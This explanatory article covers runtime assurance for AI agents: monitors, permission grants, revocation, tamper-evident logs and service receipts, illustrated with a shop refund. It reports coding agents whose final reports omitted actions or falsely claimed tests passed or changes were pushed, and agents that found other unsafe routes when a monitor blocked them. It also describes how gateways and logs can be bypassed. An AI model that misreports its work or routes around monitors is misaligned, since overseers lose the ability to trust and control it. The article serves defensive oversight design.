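# Runtime Assurance for AI Agents: Checking Actions After Execution, Calibrating Permissions and Revoking Them

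## What runtime assurance means for an AI agent

Runtime assurance is a way of keeping a system within its rules while it operates. A separate component checks what the system is about to do and can intervene. Engineers developed it for aircraft, industrial plant and other machinery whose control software was too complex to prove correct beforehand. Researchers now apply it to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. An agent that answers a shop's customers may also issue refunds, edit orders and write to suppliers, using permissions that someone granted earlier. Runtime assurance for such an agent includes checking each action before and after it runs, adjusting what the agent may do next based on past results, and revoking permissions that should no longer apply.

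### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. To let it act, developers give it a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its arguments, and the model answers with a structured request that names one tool and fills in the arguments. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a host program executes the request and returns the result to the model's input, where it can influence the next choice. The host program, or runtime, holds the credentials (keys, passwords or tokens) that outside services accept. To issue a refund, for example, the model writes a request for $40 on a certain order, the runtime attaches the shop's key and sends it, and the payment company moves the money. The paper cites a count of 177,436 agent tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories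 for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools.

The person who asked for the task, the model that chose the action, the runtime that held the key and the service that received the request may all be different parties. This makes possible what security researchers call the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. A customer who emails "refund me $400" has no authority over the shop's account, but the runtime does, and the email is now part of the text the model uses to choose its next action.

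Authentication establishes who is calling, while authorisation determines what the caller may do. The shop's key proves to the payment company that the request came from the shop's agent, but not that anyone at the shop agreed to this refund. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) make a similar distinction for the text an agent reads, where a retrieved document can supply facts for a decision but cannot approve it. The same applies to the model's own output, so a statement from the model that a manager has approved the refund is not evidence of approval.

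A *grant* is a recorded permission that names who may do what, to which object, within which limits and until when. An *approval* is the decision, by a person or an automated policy service, that creates a grant. An *effect* is a lasting change outside the agent, such as a payment or a sent message. The *commit point* is the last moment at which a system can still withhold an effect. A *gateway* is a component between the agent and its tools that allows or denies each call. A queue or a network connection often separates the gateway from the commit point, and much can change after the gateway allows a call and before the call reaches that point.

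Attempted actions and their effects need separate records, as *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) shows with an example. Suppose a monitor enforces the rule "the agent never requests an unapproved action", and the gateway blocks one such request. The rule is still permanently broken because the agent made the request, so a gateway that denies everything while a rule is broken will also refuse later valid requests. Ferrando proposes a gate that decides whether to permit the current request based on what has actually happened so far, and a separate audit monitor that records the bad attempt.

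### Where the idea comes from

Runtime verification, named after a 2001 workshop, checks a running program's events against a formal rule. A typical rule is that a Java program must check that a list has another item before fetching it. A small monitor reads the events in order and raises an alarm if the program skips the check. The monitor examines only the runs that take place, so it cannot prove that every possible run follows the rule, but it works on programs far too large for such a proof.

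The power to take over comes from control engineering, particularly computer scientist Lui Sha's Simplex architecture. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted to let factories replace control software while the plant kept running, because managers were keeping outdated equipment for fear of a faulty upgrade. They demonstrated the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it, and invited audience members to put arbitrary bugs into the control program. They reported that the changes could improve control of the pendulum but not degrade it.

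Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explained the principle with a sorting example that uses two programs, a fast one that nobody can verify and bubble sort, which is slow but proven correct. A verified checker lets the fast program rearrange the items without adding, deleting or altering any, then confirms that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, bubble sort sorts the items instead. The output is always correct no matter who or what does the fast sorting, which Sha notes could even be a human. His real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its sophisticated main flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler secondary controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, can handle.

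Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the general rule. Let x be the present state of the machine, u the input that the main controller wants, F a model that predicts the next state, S a set of safe states and b the input from a backup controller:

Execute u if F(x, u) lies in S; otherwise execute b.

S contains only states from which the backup controller can keep the machine within its limits from then on. This excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but it is outside S because braking cannot prevent the crash. If F is accurate and the backup does what the designers proved it would, the guarantee holds for any main controller and gets no harder to verify as that controller grows more complex, which is attractive when the controller is a language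 model.

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system predicted the collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up. Its designers had ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions", and Hobbs and colleagues call this order critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Operators of AI agents are similarly tempted to switch off a gateway that keeps denying legitimate calls.

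### What carries over to agents, and what does not

The idea of an independent monitor that can intervene carries over well to AI agents. The monitor in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) checks each proposed tool call before it runs and can block it, redirect it to a safer alternative or escalate it to a human. It can also withhold a tool's result from the agent, but this doesn't undo what the tool has already done.

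Ferrando sets out the conditions under which such a gate prevents unauthorised effects. Every effect must pass through a point where the gate can hold it. Decisions and effects must happen one at a time, so that the gate checks each request against the effects that have actually occurred. The gate must reject every effect that would break the rule, and both a rejection and a gate failure must stop the call. Under these conditions, a short induction proves that the history stays safe. It is safe at the start because it is empty, and each effect the gate releases keeps it safe. The proof fails if even one tool call bypasses the gate, or if the gate allows calls when its monitor times out.

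The backup controller is harder to transfer. An F-16 about to hit the ground should nearly always level its wings and pull up, but there is no comparable default for a half-settled customer complaint. The gateway can always deny a call, and delaying a refund for an hour does little harm. But if the agent has already cancelled the order, denying the refund leaves the customer with neither the goods nor the money. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) offers two fallbacks for an agent outside its certified conditions, a restricted plan or a human takeover. Neither is a second, verified agent that finishes the job. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls applying Simplex to language-model agents "non-trivial" for a related reason, because their failures come from deviations in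 probabilistic reasoning and lapses in following protocols, whereas older safety engineering dealt with hardware faults and explicit logic errors.

Some evidence suggests that agents perform poorly when a monitor blocks their actions without providing a fallback. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how developers specify, verify and enforce rules for agents. In one of them, on agents that carry out transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Simplex hands control to a different controller after an intervention, whereas the same model usually chooses a blocked agent's next action. These results come from a single study that nobody has replicated, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main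 claims the lowest grade of certainty.

The other difficulty is writing the rules precisely enough to check. An engineer can write "stay above the terrain" as an inequality, but a shop's refund policy that tells staff to be generous with loyal customers and careful with worn goods is harder to formalize. Bensalem and colleagues list translating such informal intent into checkable rules as an open problem. On one benchmark in the review by Dantas and colleagues, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. That benchmark covered planning problems, so it is only indirect evidence about permissions.

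A grant avoids part of this problem because whoever approves it makes the judgement. Software can compare an order number, an amount and a deadline exactly without assessing whether the customer deserved the money. Broader policies, such as the "runtime assurance contract" proposed in *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), must also specify which actions an agent may take alone and which need review.

### One refund from grant to revocation

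For example, a supervisor at an online shop might read a complaint and approve one $40 refund on order 1174, which an AI support agent can issue until 17:00. The approval creates a grant that names the agent, the action, the order, the amount, the number of refunds and the deadline. If the system stores only "may issue refunds", it loses these limits, and the agent can also refund order 1175.

The model then proposes the refund. The gateway compares the request with the grant, the runtime sends it, and the payment company commits the transfer. If the connection drops after the transfer but before the confirmation arrives, the agent may try again and the customer may receive $80.

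*Reconciliation* means comparing the effects that occurred with the grants that were meant to cover them. The shop checks the payment company's ledger for one refund of $40 on order 1174, committed before 17:00. Anything beyond that is an *unauthorised effect*, meaning an effect that no valid grant covered when it was committed. It is still unauthorised if the customer is happy and the complaint is closed. A shop that reads the agent's own log instead of the ledger could miss the second payment.

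The shop then uses the result for *calibration*, which means adjusting estimates, approval thresholds or permission levels to fit observed error rates. One correct refund is almost no evidence, but several hundred might justify letting the agent make small refunds without a supervisor. The danger is that the shop also lets the agent make $400 refunds unsupervised, when it has no record of how the agent handles refunds that large.

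*Revocation* means withdrawing a grant before it expires. Suppose that at 14:30, before the agent has paid anything, the customer finds the missing parcel and the supervisor cancels the refund. A request that passed the gateway at 14:25 may still be in a queue, and the payment may go out at 14:35 anyway.

### Checks that go out of date

Programmers know this last fault as a *time of check to time of use* error, in which a program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts on the old answer. In the textbook case, a program confirms that a user may write to a file, an attacker swaps in a different file, and the program writes to the wrong one. Agents lengthen the time between check and use because they queue work, wait for people and pass tasks to other agents. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a queued message that becomes invalid because the contact has changed or the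 approval has been withdrawn. They also describe a system called ZTAC, which identifies the exact object before authorising an operation, then checks at the moment of use that the operation reaches that same object.

Checking again later shortens the interval between the check and the action but doesn't always eliminate it. Two copies of the support agent might each look up order 1174, find that no refund has gone out, and pay $40. A second check just before payment also fails if both copies check before either pays. For operations that run at the same time, Ferrando proposes either an atomic check and release, in which no other operation can occur between the decision and the effect, or a separate argument that the overlap is harmless. A log that lists the events in the right order doesn't show that the check and release were atomic or that the overlap was harmless.

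### Access tokens and refresh tokens

Many agents reach outside services through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. After the person consents, an authorisation server issues an *access token*, a string that the application sends with each request. The token carries, or points to, a list of permitted operations (its scopes) and an expiry time that is often an hour or less. The server may also issue a longer-lasting *refresh token*, which the application sends only to the authorisation server to get a new access token. With a refresh token, the agent can work for days without asking the person for consent again.

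Cancelling the refresh token stops the supply of new access tokens but does not necessarily stop the one already in use. Some services validate an access token themselves, using its signature and expiry time, and accept it until it expires. Others check each token with the authorisation server, which requires an extra request but makes a cancellation take effect sooner. Designers can shorten the remaining delay with short token lifetimes, revocation messages or leases, which are grants that lapse unless renewed.

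Scopes are also much broader than most grants. Zhou and Zhang describe the MCP authorisation specification, which builds on OAuth 2.1, as standardising "coarse-grained scopes". A token might therefore cover refunds in general without specifying order 1174 or the $40 limit. If the server issued the token at 16:30 and it lasted one hour, the payment company would accept it until 17:30, half an hour after the supervisor's grant had ended, unless the company or the gateway also checked the grant.

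## Records of what an agent did

When the shop checks a refund afterwards, it may have up to five records. The agent writes a closing message to the supervisor. The framework that runs the agent keeps a trace of each tool call and its result, and the gateway logs the calls it allows or denies. The payment company has its own ledger. It may also issue a *receipt*, a signed record of an action or decision from the component that performed or observed it. How far the shop can trust each record depends mostly on who wrote it.

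*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) labels every log entry with its source. An accountable observation is a "fact", a statement from the agent is an "assertion", and an evaluator's judgement is a "signal". In one example, three exceptions found in a case file are facts, while the agent's conclusion, "one material issue, recommend bind", is an assertion. The label doesn't make an entry true, but it keeps readers from later mistaking the agent's opinion for an observation.

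### The agent's own report

Developers who hand a task to a coding agent often read only the message it writes at the end. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such messages with the logs of 5,851 real sessions, in which agents made 355,942 tool calls. The framework recorded each call as it happened, so the agent had no hand in writing the log. A language model extracted the individual claims from each message. Simple rules, plus a model for the harder cases, then linked each claim to at most one logged action. The study's main measure is

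omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to ÷ all logged actions).

Omission averaged 0.906 across 5,115 sessions, so a report referred to about one action in eleven. The rate is high partly because each claim could match only one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, so a report of that length could cover at most 7% of such a session, however honest it was. For example, "I read the configuration files" may fairly summarize a dozen reads, but it could match only one of them. Omission measures how much reports leave out and provides little evidence of how often they are false.

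A second test gave a model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. Its lists matched the logs with an average F1 score of 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and invented items. The omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so omissions gave little warning of such changes.

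The reports also drifted towards the agent's original plan, but mainly when the agent had departed from it. To measure this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of six action types, such as reading, writing and executing, and computed

repair = LCS(R, P)/|R| − LCS(R, L)/|R|,

where LCS is the length of the longest sequence of types that appears in both records in the same order, and |R| is the length of the report. A positive value means that the report resembles the plan more than it resembles what the agent did. Across 2,327 sessions the median was exactly zero. When agents followed their plans to the letter, reports tended to match the log. The further agents strayed, the more their reports resembled the abandoned plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. A separate regression found the same link, and its coefficient shrank by only about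 5% after controls for the length of all three records. The measures of straying and of repair both use the same log, so an unusual log could push both up, and four claims make for a coarse index. The study doesn't show that the agents meant to mislead anyone.

Researchers tried to count agents' false claims by having a model judge whether the log supported each claim, but the model often disagreed with a human reader. On a sample of 99 claims, the model judged 67% to be supported and the human judged 36%, so the researchers drew no conclusion from the model's overall rate. One agent in the study reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files, and another reported pushing its changes when the log contained no push command. A support agent could similarly write "I've refunded the customer" without having contacted the payment company. But every session in the study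 involved coding, and 83% came from one product, Claude Code, so the percentages may not hold for support agents.

### Traces and gateway logs

A framework's trace is better evidence than the agent's message because ordinary software writes it, one call at a time. But Figuera (2026) argues in *Notarized Agents* that a compromised agent may control the code that writes its trace, and that the company operating the agent can edit the trace before the agent's owner reads it. A trace also shows the result of a call only if the response reached the agent. If the connection drops after the payment company has moved the money, the trace ends with a timeout.

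The agent has less opportunity to tamper with a gateway's log, since the gateway runs separately. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for such gateways, treats the model, the agent framework and all tool outputs as untrusted, and the gateway and its keys as trusted. Anyone who takes over the gateway can therefore falsify the records too. A gateway logs only the calls that pass through it. Errico lists direct web requests, raw database connections, local file access and shell commands among the actions that a gateway for a tool protocol doesn't cover.

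### The fields that connect a grant to an effect

A later check has to match each effect to the grant the agent acted under, so the record must contain enough to identify both. For the $40 refund on order 1174, the record needs roughly the following.

| Field | Example | Why a later check needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Grant identifier and version | Grant 88, version 1 | The supervisor may have changed the limits since |
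| Action in canonical form | Refund, order 1174 | Two systems may write the same request differently |
| Arguments or their digest | $40 to the original card | The grant limits the amount |
| Time | 14:02 | The grant ends at 17:00 |
| Decision | Allowed | An effect after a denial points to a bypass |
| Effect observed by the service | Transaction number, $40 paid | An allowed call may fail or run twice |

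The *canonical form* of a request fixes its field order, spacing and number format, so that equivalent requests produce identical text. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns that text into a short digest. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest. A shop can therefore store a digest in place of a customer's details and later check whether a copy of those details matches the original. The digest hides little when the original text is easy to guess, since anyone who has the digest can hash every refund amount under $100 and see which one matches.

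*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) computes the digest from the full arguments before removing private fields from the copy it sends to the policy service. If the shop later decides to share fewer fields, its old digests remain valid. *ZeroGate* (2026) stores one digest of the bytes sent and another of the whole action, including its destination. These two differ even when nothing has gone wrong, so checkers have to compare digests of the same kind.

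*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gateway that bases its records on the canonical form of each request. In a sample trace, three versions of one email request, with reordered fields, a stray space or an empty extra field, reduce to the same text and hash. The sample record contains that hash, the policy version, a digest of the system's state, the decision, the time and the hash of the previous record. An auditor can rerun the decision under the same policy and state to check whether the outcome matches. The record has no grant identifier. It also lacks a result from the email service, so it is evidence of the gateway's decision but not of whether the email was sent.

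A content hash also can't distinguish between two identical actions that were both intended. If the shop owes a customer two separate $20 payments on one order, both requests have the same hash unless each includes its own operation number. Fatmi uses the hash to suppress duplicates, so without such a number Faramesh would presumably treat the second payment as a repeat of the first.

AARM requires a fuller record. For every action, including denied ones, the gateway must sign a receipt that contains:

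- the tool, operation, parameters and time
- the session and the context accumulated so far
- the person, service account and agent involved, with their privileges
- the decision, the policy it matched and the reason
- any approval or deferral, with who or what resolved it and when
- the outcome, with error details if the action failed

The outcome field is the main improvement on the Faramesh sample, but the gateway can fill it in only from the tool's response. The receipt for a refund that timed out would contain an error even if the customer had received the money. Errico asks for the matching policy and the approver but not the identifier of a particular grant, which an implementer would have to add.

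Blocked actions need records because a missing entry could otherwise mean either that the action didn't run or that it wasn't recorded. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) creates a "non-execution proof" for calls that the system blocked or the agent abandoned. It also computes a completeness ratio for each action, which is the share of expected receipts that exist. A refund with three of its four expected receipts has a ratio of 0.75. The ratio can be computed only for actions that somebody already knows about.

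### A chained log of three refunds

A signature on each record exposes changes to that record, but someone who controls the storage can still delete the record entirely. AARM only partly addresses this problem. It requires signed receipts but recommends chaining only for the log of session context, and it lists chained storage for receipts as a research direction.

In a *hash chain*, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. *Traceable World State* (2026), which describes a log for robots, defines the hash of entry i as

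h(i) = SHA256(C(v, i, h(i−1), u)),

where v is the version of the record format, u is the content of the entry and C puts everything into canonical form. Below is a log of three refunds, with invented four-character hashes in place of the real 64-character ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14:02, grant 88, $40, order 1174, allowed | none | 7c1e |
| 1 | 14:09, grant 89, $25, order 1180, allowed | 7c1e | b350 |
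| 2 | 14:21, grant 90, $60, order 1192, allowed | b350 | 09fa |

If someone changes the $25 in entry 1 to $250, a checker that recomputes the entry's hash gets, say, d81a, which doesn't match the stored b350. The forger can store d81a instead, but entry 2 still has b350 as its previous hash, so the mismatch is now there. If the forger also updates entry 2 and recomputes its hash, the chain is consistent again and ends in a new hash, say 4e67. Only someone who kept a copy of the old final hash, 09fa, can now detect the change. Detecting that someone has cut entry 2 off the end also requires that copy, because entries 0 and 1 form a valid chain by themselves.

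Suppose that at 14:15 a script uses the shop's key to send a $90 refund on order 1201 straight to the payment company. The gateway never receives the request, so it writes no entry. The three existing entries still have consecutive numbers and matching hashes, and the log passes every test, including a comparison with the saved final hash. But the payment company's ledger has four refunds, and the shop can find the fourth only by comparing that ledger with the log.

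Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, set out the conditions under which a log contains every effect. Only one component may hold credentials that can change anything, and before each change it must send an entry to a recorder and wait for a signed acknowledgement. If no other credentials work and nobody has stolen the recorder's key, every change has an earlier entry. The script in the example breaks the first condition because it has the shop's key. Even when the conditions hold, an entry doesn't prove that a refund was paid, because the component could crash after the acknowledgement but before the payment.

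Their main theorem limits the chance that an attacker gets a log accepted although the system really broke its rules. Leaving out the tiny chance of forging a signature or finding two inputs with the same hash, that chance is at most

ε(tc) + ε(dep) + ε(clock),

the probabilities of an unrecorded effect, an undeclared input and a clock fault. These depend on how well the operator manages its credentials and machines, and cryptography can't reduce them. In tests with 10,000 trials per attack type, a single-machine prototype rejected every log with altered, reordered or deleted entries, and every log with a write that lacked a gateway decision. Rhodes and Kang say themselves that this follows from the construction. The unauthorised writes in those tests were in the log, where the checker could find them, while a write like the $90 refund would count towards ε(tc).

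Faramesh's figures leave some doubt on the same point. Its tool-running component should act only on a signed permit from the gateway, and Fatmi defines coverage as 1 minus the share of attempts that ran without a permit. Coverage in normal operation was 0.9993, so about seven in 10,000 attempts ran without one. Fatmi attributes these to faults and malformed requests that the test program injected, but also reports that no deliberate bypass attempt succeeded, and doesn't reconcile the two results.

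### Signed mandates

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) has the person who grants a permission sign it, and also keeps a chained log of its use. A *mandate* is a signed file that states who is granting authority, to which agent, for which tools and for how long, along with any conditions and whether the agent may delegate. Each permitted tool has limits on its arguments, an optional quota, and an instruction to run automatically, ask a human or refuse. The supervisor's mandate could allow one refund of up to $40 on order 1174 until 17:00. Changing the $40 to $400 later would invalidate the supervisor's signature.

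A proxy between the agent and its tools checks each call against the mandate using fixed rules and no language model, and permits, escalates or denies it. For each decision it logs the time, the call, the exact mandates and versions that applied, the decision, the result of every test and a chain hash. It can replace sensitive arguments with digests. This covers nearly all the fields needed to match a grant to an effect. The record format has no field for the effect itself, though according to the paper the proxy also logs tool results. Nobody edits old entries, so a principal who approves an action after the fact adds a new one.

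To catch a forger who recomputes the whole chain, the proxy periodically combines a batch of records into a single hash, called a Merkle root, and an outside authority signs it with the time. If the proxy had done this at 14:30, any later change to the records of the three refunds would conflict with the signed hash. An operator can still drop or rewrite entries before the next timestamp. Racioppi acknowledges this limitation and suggests shorter intervals or a second signer. The limitation weakens the paper's other claim, that an auditor can verify the log's completeness without trusting the operator. Mandato is still being built and has no test results. One of its targets is to log every call that reaches the tools, even when the proxy restarts midway.

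### Receipts from the receiving service

All the logs described so far, and many signed receipts, belong to whoever runs the agent. In *CATP* (2026), for instance, a receipt ties a decision to one log entry and to the chain up to that point, but it can't prove that the host was honest or did things in the order it recorded. The receipt also doesn't cover later entries or any logs the host doesn't disclose. Rhodes and Kang's records have a similar limit because the operator owns the gateway and recorder that sign them.

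Figuera proposes that the service receiving the call should sign instead. In his protocol, Sello, the agent presents an authorisation token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The payment company checks the token, makes the refund and writes a receipt with an agent identifier, the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and adds it to a public log that outside witnesses monitor for changes. The shop later searches the log for a hash of the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

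Neither the agent nor its operator has the payment company's signing key, so neither can forge a receipt. Receipts add little for a shop that can already download the company's ledger. They are more useful when an agent calls dozens of services, or when the shop has to convince a third party such as an auditor or a court. The shop still needs the gateway's record to match a receipt to a grant, because the receipt refers to a token that may cover many refunds. It can compare the input digest in the receipt with the one in the gateway's record if the gateway and the payment company use the same canonical form.

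A valid receipt shows only that the service made a particular statement. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) states that, for messages between organisations, a verified receipt doesn't establish that anything happened downstream. The payment company might sign a receipt for a refund that the customer's bank rejects the next day. It could also collude with the operator and sign a receipt for something that never happened.

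A valid receipt also doesn't show that the set is complete. If a log operator returns only ten of twenty receipts, those ten still pass every check. Figuera suggests that the log could sign a statement that its answer is complete, owners could download the whole log, or services could publish to several logs at once. None of these measures would expose the $90 refund, because the script didn't use the agent's token and the shop's search wouldn't find it.

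Receipts take little computing time. On a laptop with a simulated log, creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28, not counting network delays. But services have no reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. He thinks regulation, or payment systems that settle only with services that provide receipts, might change this.

Several people have submitted competing receipt formats to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, but these are individual drafts that it hasn't endorsed. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) covers the decision to allow or deny a call. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) covers the call itself and lets the caller add a second signature to the same record. In *Execution Outcome Attestation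 for AI Agents and Automated Systems*, Morrow and Sogomonian (2026) propose receipts for outcomes, arguing that certifying a system as trustworthy doesn't show that it did what it claims. For now, a shop that wants the payment company's record of a refund has to get it from the ledger. Matching that record to the shop's own is much easier if the shop's gateway saved the transaction number when the refund went out.

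## Comparing an executed action with what was authorised

To check a refund, the shop looks it up in the payment company's ledger, finds the grants that might cover it, tests the refund against each one and records the result. It starts from the ledger because a check that starts from the gateway's log would miss any refund the gateway didn't log. A second pass, from each grant to the ledger, finds approved refunds that never went out.

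### Finding the effect and the grants

An action can change more than the record it names. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks invoice 4711 as paid. The database makes the update and reports success, but it also has a trigger, a small program that runs automatically when a record changes. The trigger adds a notification that nobody approved. A checker that only rereads the invoice finds it marked as paid and misses the notification.

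Their system, EffectMatch, therefore compares two lists. A is the list of changes that the approver accepted before the action ran, and E is the list of changes that the action actually made. The result is

- exact, if E is complete and E = A
- diverged, if E is complete and E ≠ A
- indeterminate, if the system can't establish that E is complete.

Both lists count repeats, so two $40 refunds don't match an approval for one. A list of individual changes also includes changes that cancel each other out, which a before-and-after comparison misses. If an agent refunds $40 and then charges the customer's card $40, the balance is back where it started, but the ledger has two new entries.

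A before-and-after comparison also doesn't show who made a change. In one test, EffectMatch read back issues on the code-hosting site GitHub and compared them with their approved contents. It detected all 40 titles that the researchers had altered separately, but it couldn't attribute a change to a particular request. A payment ledger is better evidence of where a change came from because each entry has its own transaction number.

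The list of authorised actions and the list of executed actions should both come from a source other than the agent. If the agent writes either one, the comparison only tests whether the agent's own account is consistent.

Next, the shop finds the grants. If the gateway saved a grant identifier with the transaction number, the shop can look up the grant directly. Otherwise it searches for grants that name the same action and order. It has to use the grants as they stood when the payment company committed the refund. Grant 88 has expired by the time the shop runs its check at 18:00, but it was live when the refund went out at 14:02. If the supervisor raises a limit from $40 to $60 at 15:00, the new limit doesn't cover a $60 refund from an hour earlier.

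### The possible results

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) records separately whether an agent completed its task and whether it had permission for what it did. The paper's main categories of results are also suitable for checking actions after execution.

| Result | What the shop finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised completion | The effect occurred and one grant fully covered it | $40 paid on order 1174 at 14:02 |
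| Unauthorised effect | The effect occurred and no grant covered it | A second $40 paid on order 1174 |
| Safe non-completion | The system withheld the effect | The gateway denied a refund after the supervisor cancelled it |
| Missing evidence | A record needed for the decision is absent | The ledger lists a refund, but the shop has lost that day's grants |

The last class works differently after execution. In Santos-Grueiro's experiments, the service withholds an effect if required evidence is missing, but a shop that notices the missing evidence at 18:00 may have already sent the money. It then has to investigate before it counts the refund as authorised or unauthorised.

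A missing record is also different from a missing grant. The $90 refund that a script sent on order 1201 is unauthorised because the shop has its full list of grants and none is for that order. If the shop had lost the list, the same refund would be a case of missing evidence. A refund that timed out but may still go through fits none of the four classes until the shop learns its outcome.

### Five kinds of evidence

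Santos-Grueiro requires up to five kinds of evidence to decide whether a grant covered an effect. He designed the test for the moment when a service commits a change, but it can also be applied later, using stored records of that moment.

| Evidence | Question | For the $40 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Was a permission live, and did it name this exact effect? | The supervisor's grant for order 1174 ran until 17:00 |
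| Premise | Were the facts behind the approval still true? | The parcel was still missing |
| Dependency | Had the required earlier steps finished? | The courier had closed its search |
| Binding | Did the executed request match the approved one? | The ledger lists $40, order 1174 and the original card |
| Eligibility | Was this route to the effect still open? | Nobody had cancelled the support session that sent the request |

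Each kind of evidence can fail while the others hold. Suppose the customer finds the parcel at 13:50 and tells the courier, but nobody tells the supervisor. At 14:02 the grant is live, the amount is right and the session is open, but the supervisor approved the refund because the parcel was missing, and it no longer is. Whether this refund counts as unauthorised depends on whether the shop had declared as a condition that the parcel must be missing. Santos-Grueiro requires every policy to include a grant and a binding. The other three are optional, so a shop that leaves a relevant fact out of its policy will never check it.

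The evidence usually has different owners. The supervisor's approval system holds the record of the grant, the courier holds the record of the parcel, and the agent's runtime holds the record of the session. Each owner signs its own statement, and the agent can pass on a reference to a statement but can't write or alter one. The owners must also keep past records so that the shop can check the action later. If the courier's system stores only the parcel's current status, the shop can't find out at 18:00 what the status was at 14:02.

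An action is authorised if at least one complete set of evidence supports it. If two supervisors approve the same refund and one withdraws approval, the other's still covers it. A checker that examines only the grant in the gateway's record could raise a false alarm if that grant was the one withdrawn, so it should check for other grants that cover the refund before reporting it as unauthorised.

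### Combining evidence from two approvals

A checker can find valid evidence of every required kind and still reach the wrong answer if the evidence comes from different approvals. Santos-Grueiro calls this *evidence pooling* and gives the example of a support ticket whose version number increases by one with each edit.

1. The ticket is at version 7, and a supervisor gives approval 3 for a change to it.
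2. Somebody edits the ticket, which is now at version 8.
3. The supervisor looks at the new version and gives approval 4 for the same change.
4. The supervisor revokes approval 4. Nobody revokes approval 3.
5. The agent makes the change.

Approval 3 is live, but the supervisor gave it for a version that no longer exists. Approval 4 was for the right version, but the supervisor has withdrawn it. So no live approval covers the change. A checker that tests each fact separately reaches the opposite conclusion:

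| | Is the grant live? | Was it given at the current version? | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, version 7 | No |
| Approval 4 | No, revoked | Yes, version 8 | No |
| At least one of the two | Yes | Yes | Accepted by mistake |

The checker looks for a live grant and finds approval 3. It then looks for a statement that matches the current version and finds the one issued with approval 4. Both are genuine and up to date, so the error can occur without forgery.

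The faulty checker tests only whether each kind of evidence comes from some approval, so different kinds can come from different approvals. It should test whether a single approval supplies every kind. Santos-Grueiro writes this condition as ∃J ∀slot, where J is the full set of evidence for one approval and a slot is one kind of evidence. To enforce it, each owner puts the approval's identifier on its statement, and the checker rejects any set with mixed identifiers. If the approval system knows the version number, a simpler design is to write it into the grant itself.

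Santos-Grueiro used the proof-checking program Lean to verify that, in his model, the rule never accepts a change without a live approval for the current version. The proof assumes that the owners are honest and never reuse an identifier. If the approval system gave approvals 3 and 4 the same identifier, the mixed set would pass. Pooling is a known flaw in a plausible design, but it appears only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed and isn't yet known to have caused any incident.

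### Seventeen fixed vulnerabilities

Simpler mismatches have occurred in real products. Santos-Grueiro reviewed public security advisories for the personal agent OpenClaw, the code editor Cursor and the coding agent Claude Code. In 17 of them, the product produced a lasting effect outside what an approval or an operator's rule allowed. He counted only advisories that named a fixed version, so the vendors have since fixed all 17 flaws.

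In 12 of the 17 cases, the approval didn't cover what the product did, even though nothing changed between the approval and the action. One product let a user approve a plugin at a fixed version of its code, then installed the newest code on a branch with the same name. In another case, a user gave standing permission for one exact command, and the product later accepted the same program with different arguments.

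In the other five, the approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed. For example, a user approved a command that ran a script, and the product still ran the command after the script's contents had changed. The command itself was the same, so a later check that compared only its text would find a match. To detect the change, the checker would also need digests of the script from the time of approval and the time it ran.

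Each vendor's fix checks one additional fact, usually when the action runs. By Santos-Grueiro's count, 14 of the 17 fixes concern the grant's scope, whether the grant is still current, or a detail of the request, all of which every policy of his kind has to check. The other three concern outside facts, such as the script's contents, that the policy's author would have had to think of beforehand. In seven of the scope mismatches, the fix was to record more of the request or show more of it to the approver. A later comparison couldn't have settled those cases reliably because the stored approval was too vague.

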